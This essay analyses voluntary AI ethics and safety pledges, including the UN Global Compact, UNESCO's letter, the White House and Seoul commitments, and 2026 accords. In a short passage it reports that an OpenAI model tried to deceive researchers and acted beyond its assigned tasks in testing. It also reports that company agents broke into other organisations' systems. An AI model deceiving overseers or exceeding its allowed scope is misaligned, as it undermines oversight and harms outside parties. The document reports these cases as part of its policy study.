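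Several findings about the Compact also depend on its having a sponsor. Thrall suggested that members could answer complaints in public more safely because they were associated with the UN, and a company with only its own principles lacks that protection. Kayser and colleagues saw an incentive for sincere members to expose hypocrites, but it largely disappears when each company has a separate text. On these two points, a company's own principles are likely to do less good than the Compact.

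A company that writes its own principles can also engage in what Floridi called "ethics shopping", picking principles that already fit its behaviour. He counted more than seventy sets of recommendations on AI ethics from the previous two years. Compact members cannot do this, since they all endorse the same ten principles. If a company chooses its principles well, C is close to zero, because it already does what they require. Nobody could then show that it had shirked, but the public would have gained nothing from the pledge.

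Finally, a pledge is easier to study when it has a sponsor. Berliner and Prakash could compare companies before and after joining the Global Compact because the UN publishes who joined and when. To repeat the comparison with corporate AI principles, researchers would have to find out when each company adopted its text, decide which texts count as equivalent, and track every revision. Government-sponsored pledges, such as those that AI developers made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, are easier to study because they also have a public record of who joined and when.

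### The letter to UNESCO

The eight signatories were Microsoft, Salesforce, Mastercard, Lenovo, LG AI Research, Telefónica, the food technology company INNIT, and GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators. They signed in Kranj, Slovenia, and promised to build the values of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence into their work. UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation, which is not legally binding, in 2021.

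Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Announces Agreement by 8 Global Tech Companies to Apply AI Ethics* describes the two-page text. The companies accepted that they must look for the harmful effects of AI and act in time to prevent, reduce or remedy them, in line with domestic law. They called this "an ethical minimum". They agreed that testing a system before release is essential, but that they also need to assess risks after release because updates and further training can change the system. The text ends with a more modest specific commitment to collaborate with UNESCO on building ethical and responsible AI.

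These terms are somewhat more concrete than the Compact's. An outsider could ask a signatory whether it tested a given product before release and again after an update. But the companies set no standard for an adequate test and no date for showing the results. UNESCO announced in its press release, *AI Ethics*, that the agreement "compels the companies" to play their full part in guaranteeing human rights. Neither the press release nor Media Rights Agenda's account mentions a reporting duty, an outside check or a penalty, so "compels" looks much too strong.

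The letter also carries the risk that CorpWatch saw in the Compact. UN News' *World News in Brief* reported that leading technology companies had signed "a ground-breaking agreement with the UN". The companies received this good publicity on the day they signed, before anyone could know whether they would do anything differently. The term "bluewashing" applies more literally to this letter than to the other AI pledges considered here, though whether the charge is true depends on what the signatories did next.

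UNESCO's main forum for companies, the Business Council for Ethics of AI, is more like the learning network Ruggie described than an inspectorate. Microsoft and Telefónica, both signatories, chair it. Its tasks include designing and applying UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, so companies are helping to design an assessment they may later undergo. Their involvement could make it more practical, but it is a poor substitute for independent assessment. When Salesforce joined the council, UNESCO announced that the company would also conduct impact assessments and run awareness campaigns, but did not mention publishing the assessments.

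Some signatories do describe their own AI ethics practices. Digital Watch's *AI That Empowers Safety Growth and Social Inclusion in Action*, a report on a conference session, records that LG issues a yearly accountability report on AI ethics. Microsoft has a programme for reviewing sensitive uses of AI and draws on UNESCO's guidelines. The World Benchmarking Alliance found that only one assessment came close to its criteria, an assessment Microsoft had commissioned of technology licensed to law enforcement agencies. These are signs of real work, but they don't show that the letter caused it, because Microsoft and LG may have signed because they were already doing such things.

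UNESCO has since helped to build something closer to a common reporting system. The AI Company Data Initiative, which it runs with the Thomson Reuters Foundation, began in 2024 and is based on the Recommendation. Its researchers used a language model to extract information from companies' public documents, spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample, and invited companies to correct and add to the results. Investors can use the data on individual companies, but the published findings are mostly totals by sector, region or size, so readers cannot test the letter's effect by comparing the eight signatories with other companies.

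Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 43.7 per cent of the companies publicly reported an AI strategy or guidelines, and 40 per cent reported oversight by the board or one of its committees. Only 12.4 per cent reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, and 7 per cent reported assessing effects on human rights. General statements were far more common than reports of working controls, as one would expect from decoupling. But the figures cover only what companies disclosed, and the researchers recorded unclear statements as insufficient information, so a company may have controls that it has not described.

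Only 13 per cent of the companies said they followed a formal AI governance framework. Of these, 53 per cent named the EU's AI Act, 12 per cent a framework from the US standards agency NIST, and 10 per cent international technical standards. UNESCO's Recommendation was among the listed options but did not reach the top three, so at most about forty of the 2,972 companies can have cited it. For most companies, then, citing UNESCO does not yet seem to offer much reputational benefit, which makes large-scale bluewashing through UNESCO unlikely for now. The AI Act, which is backed by fines, has evidently attracted more attention, including from companies based outside the EU.

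### What OpenAI's vocabulary can show

Researchers can also look for ethics washing by studying what a company says over time. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) did this for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They collected 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications that mention ethics, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They counted words belonging to 75 concepts, used software to group related phrases, and read the passages on ethics.

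Only 16 of the web articles, or 3.8 per cent, contained any form of "ethic". Eleven of those used it once. The article that used it most was about a new compliance officer, and used it because it was in his old job title at Uber. In 2024 the web articles used "ethics" and related forms 7 times, "risk" 386 times, and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only 7 used "ethics" in the body text.

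Of the 180 OpenAI research publications that Wilfley and colleagues reviewed, 31 mentioned ethics, about 17 per cent. Two of the three that used the word most had co-authors from outside the company. Wilfley and colleagues infer that academic partners and readers encourage OpenAI to discuss ethics explicitly, while its public articles present most concerns as safety issues. They argue that this focus on safety favours technical staff and technical risks over questions of justice and the people AI affects.

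Their evidence also does not support their conclusion that they found "significant ethics washing", because ethics washing is a gap between talk and conduct, and they measured only talk. OpenAI could have used the word "ethics" on every page without making its models safer or treating its workers better. A company that hardly mentions ethics is also an odd example of using ethics for show. If OpenAI is trying to improve its image, it relies on the word "safety", and the test would be whether its safety work matches what it says.

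Word counts have other weaknesses. The yearly figures are totals, so part of the rise in "safety" may reflect longer or more numerous articles. A word's meaning can also change. Wilfley and colleagues noticed that "policy" was very common in 2017 and 2018 for reasons that had little to do with government. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains AI by reward, use the word for the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The broader finding, that OpenAI presents its responsibilities mainly as matters of safety and risk, still holds because the difference in frequency is so large. Wilfley and colleagues call for research that compares such statements with technical practice and legal compliance.

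### Whether a promise can bind a company later

Some management scholars think the gap between a company's talk and its conduct can be useful. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued in 2013 that companies often improve by first announcing ideals they do not yet meet. Employees, customers and campaigners can quote a public promise back at the company, and managers may change its conduct to escape the embarrassment. If critics punish every promise a company has not yet met, companies may promise less.

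Patrick Haack and colleagues added a second stage in 2021. In their model, loose scrutiny at the start attracts companies that would have avoided a strict programme. Tighter scrutiny later makes it hard for them to keep pretending to comply, and some begin to comply in earnest. The Compact has never introduced that tighter scrutiny. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme admitted companies on easy terms and got better results after it added outside audits, which is at least consistent with the model.

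Google's AI principles, which had no sponsor, are a test case for the argument. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June it published principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In October it withdrew from the competition for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, giving as one reason that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

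This is roughly what Christensen and his co-authors would predict. The promise was public and specific, and Google cited it when turning down a valuable opportunity. But Google also acknowledged that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might have lost or withdrawn anyway.

In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI uses it had promised not to pursue. In the revised principles, it promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but no longer rules out weapons or surveillance by name. Google's executives explained the change by pointing to global competition over AI, and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on technology that supports national security. The old promise did leave Google more open to criticism, since journalists and human rights groups could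 point to exactly what it had removed, but Google evidently thought the change was worth it.

The promise may have influenced Google's choices for almost seven years, so the episode does not refute the argument that talk can bind. But it does show how such a promise can fail. As defence work became more attractive, Google had to give up more to keep the promise, and it could avoid this by editing the text. A Compact member can break the ten principles or leave the programme, but it cannot rewrite them. Wagner's six tests for a serious ethics scheme include a stable list of standards and independent outside oversight, and Google's principles had neither.

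Haack's second stage also requires someone who can tighten scrutiny. Regulators can now do this under the AI Act for many commercial uses of AI in Europe, but not for the promise about weapons, because the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

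## Checks of AI companies against their voluntary safety commitments

AI companies made their first major pledge to a government in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House eight promises on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen on what each company had published by the end of 2024.

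### Scoring the White House commitments

The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and to let outside experts do the same. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. They would reward outsiders who report flaws, mark audio and images made by AI, and publish what their models can and cannot do. Finally, they promised to study risks to society and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

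The White House did not define what would count as keeping any of these promises. Wang and colleagues therefore took 30 excerpts from the text and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator. The commitment on model weights became three:

| Indicator | Companies with a "yes" in the detailed scores |
|---|---|
| Stores and handles weights in a secure environment | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir |
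| Runs a programme to detect threats from insiders | Anthropic, Palantir |
| Limits access to staff whose jobs require it | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir |

A company's overall score is its share of "yes" answers, so OpenAI, with 25 out of 30, scored 83 per cent. Two researchers scored each company separately using the same documents. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments, which would also make it hard for the public to tell whether a company has kept them.

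The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple was last with 13. Every company described its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

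Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17 per cent, with 11 companies at zero, but these figures count Palantir as zero, while their detailed scores give it full marks. Using the detailed scores raises the average to 23 per cent and leaves ten companies at zero. Their overall average, 53.3 per cent before rounding, includes Palantir's points (without them it would be 52.7), so 23 per cent is probably the right figure for model weights. It is still very low for a precaution that governments have repeatedly asked for.

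Companies scored highest on marking AI-made content, averaging 92 per cent. That average is inflated because companies that made no audio or images got the points automatically, which is how Anthropic earned four of its 24 points. The eight companies that did make such content averaged 84 per cent.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Six of those seven also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the September group's average. The gap between the groups may therefore reflect the kind of company more than the date of signing. Some commitments made little sense for companies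 that mostly do not build models, so a low score for such a company is weak evidence of shirking.

### What the scores leave out

A score of zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and a company may have acted without publishing anything. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it did not show that they covered misuse, risks to society and national security. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their models. Companies also have a good reason to keep some of their security measures secret.

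The scoring could also be generous, because Wang and colleagues chose to give credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A more serious limit is that Wang and colleagues, unlike Berliner and Prakash in their work on the Compact, scored each signatory only once and scored no other companies. The scores therefore don't show how much, if any, of OpenAI's 83 per cent is due to the pledge. Some of the credited work predates the pledge. The evidence for Salesforce's point on protecting children is a source from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed.

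Researchers could better judge whether signing changed anything if they also scored the same companies on their 2022 practices and included developers that did not sign. The comparison would still be rough, because most of the leading American developers signed and sixteen companies is a small sample.

Wang and colleagues' main criticism is of the pledge's design, because nobody had the job of monitoring whether companies kept their promises or of telling the public. They make three recommendations:

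- Commitments should state a precise goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.
- Commitments should suit the particular company or its role in the supply chain.
- The public should be able to verify them, for example through a report from each company six months after signing.

The Global Compact has always had something like the third of these in its yearly reports, though its office does not check their contents. The White House asked for less than the UN in this respect. Anthropic has partly made up for this by voluntarily publishing a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. But companies can be lenient when they judge themselves. Salesforce credited itself with rewarding outsiders for finding flaws, but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

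### The frameworks that companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments secured a more demanding pledge at a summit in Seoul. Companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would set out which risks from the company's most advanced models would be intolerable and what the company would do if those risks arose. In extreme cases, companies pledged not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

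Twenty companies eventually signed, and eight of them had still published no framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight, which included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), had therefore broken the commitment. Elon Musk's xAI issued a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish one until August 2025. Anyone could check this commitment with a web search, unlike most of what companies promised the White House.

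Twelve companies published safety frameworks, though not all of them did so because of the pledge. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, and that its organisers drew on them. Even so, the rise from about three frameworks to twelve is better evidence of change than anything in the White House scores. Some of the other nine companies might have written one anyway, since the European Union was preparing rules with similar aims.

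The frameworks themselves promise rather little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that combined the best practices of all its peers would score 54 per cent. They found many of the promises too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company had kept them. These scores are not comparable with Wang and colleagues' 53 per cent, which measures whether companies did what they promised rather than how good the promises were.

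*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and proposes that they hire outsiders to check. Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, had already promised to do so.

Some companies later loosened their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt development unilaterally whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing that a lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace. The argument has some merit, because one company's pause does little if others continue. But the companies knew they had rivals when they signed in Seoul, and a promise that gives way to competition fails when it is hardest to keep.

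Governments sponsored the summit where companies made the Seoul pledge, but each company writes its own standard, including the thresholds, and can revise it. A company could therefore gain the reputation of having signed while choosing a standard it already met, and could later change that standard without leaving the pledge.

### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI has nevertheless given up a planned release over safety at least once. In September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according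 to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*.

OpenAI gave up a launch in a market where its rivals release new models every few weeks. That decision counts against the strongest version of the bluewashing charge, that companies never let safety interfere with a product. The loss was limited, though, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

One case cannot show that a pledge caused the decision. OpenAI might have shelved the agent for commercial reasons alone, since an agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product. OpenAI and Anthropic had also recently disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, so another incident would have been unusually damaging. In the earlier model of shirking, L was therefore high that month whether or not OpenAI had signed a pledge.

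One case also cannot show how often OpenAI holds models back. Outsiders would need to know how many models had failed its tests and what it did with each. They see the launches, but they learn of a cancelled model only if the company confirms it or someone leaks it. The day after OpenAI's announcement, the *New York Times* reported that the company's leaders had disregarded internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. The story appeared during OpenAI's own developer conference (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The two reports are compatible, because a company may ignore warnings when ignoring them has few consequences and heed them after an embarrassment.

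### Outside checks in the newest pledges

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Basu describes the accord as a one-page text with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

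The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the government in December. Each company must form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards must be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

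The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Its text is broader than the Accord (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build ways to shut down their models, including during training. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. But developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text sets no deadlines and, as Stanciuc (2026) observed in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, no common limits on risk.

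Government.nl lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies a day after the signing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

| Pledge | Deadlines | Outside checks | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | Outside experts test major releases; nobody checks compliance | Reports on models |
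| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Frameworks by February 2025 | Each company decides | A framework from each company |
| White House Accord, 2026 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor that the company hires | No date for audit results |
| Paris Call, 2026 | None | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format |

None of the four pledges carries a legal penalty. The Accord has the strongest outside check, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme improved after it brought in auditors. Whether the Accord's auditors will have a similar effect depends on what access they get, what standard they apply and whether anyone sees their findings. The companies choose and pay them, an arrangement that has led factory auditors to report fewer violations. The Paris Call has weaker outside checks but stronger terms on publication,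 because its signatories agreed to put findings in a shared public repository. A pledge with both the Accord's auditors and the Paris Call's repository would be better than either.

The Accord also bears on the claim about reputation. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), says the companies' chief executives stood behind Trump on the White House driveway as he answered questions about AI safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The companies had a clear motive to seek a president's endorsement, but the poll came before the signing and cannot show whether the Accord reassured anyone. Trump was not a disinterested sponsor, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million in 2025 to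 a political committee aligned with him.

### Whether the pledges displaced law

Several US states with many AI companies have passed binding laws, although Floridi's term "ethics lobbying" implies that pledges take the place of such rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require annual independent audits from 2028.

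The pledges seem to have helped in one respect, as a basis for legislation. Companies volunteered in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and California law now requires them to do so. Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly build on these documents. The White House commitments of 2023 were also meant to last only until regulations on the same issues came into force. However, legislators who borrow from the companies' frameworks may also copy their vagueness, and a law that requires a company to publish a framework does little if the framework commits the company to nothing.

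In August 2025 OpenAI tried to use voluntary agreements to avoid state requirements. It wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposing that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom signed SB 53 the next month without that general exemption. The letter is the kind of evidence that was missing for the Global Compact, since in it a company explicitly offered a voluntary agreement in place of a state's rules.

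Much of the industry's lobbying did not rely on voluntary pledges. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed an earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. A political committee with funding from Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz later chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

The case that voluntary commitments displace regulation is stronger in Washington. Basu described the Accord as making self-regulation the government's formal response to a series of safety failures. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that, on the day of the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the administration disliked regulation before the Accord. *President Donald J. Trump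 Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) describes the administration's December 2025 order against varying state AI laws as protecting innovation from costly compliance. The Accord therefore more likely resulted from that dislike than caused it.

The Accord also leaves room for later "laws or regulations", and the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Illinois may provide a clearer test, because companies that signed the Accord should have auditors a year before the state's requirement begins. A voluntary pledge will have displaced a binding rule if those companies cite their auditors as a reason to repeal or weaken the Illinois law and legislators agree.
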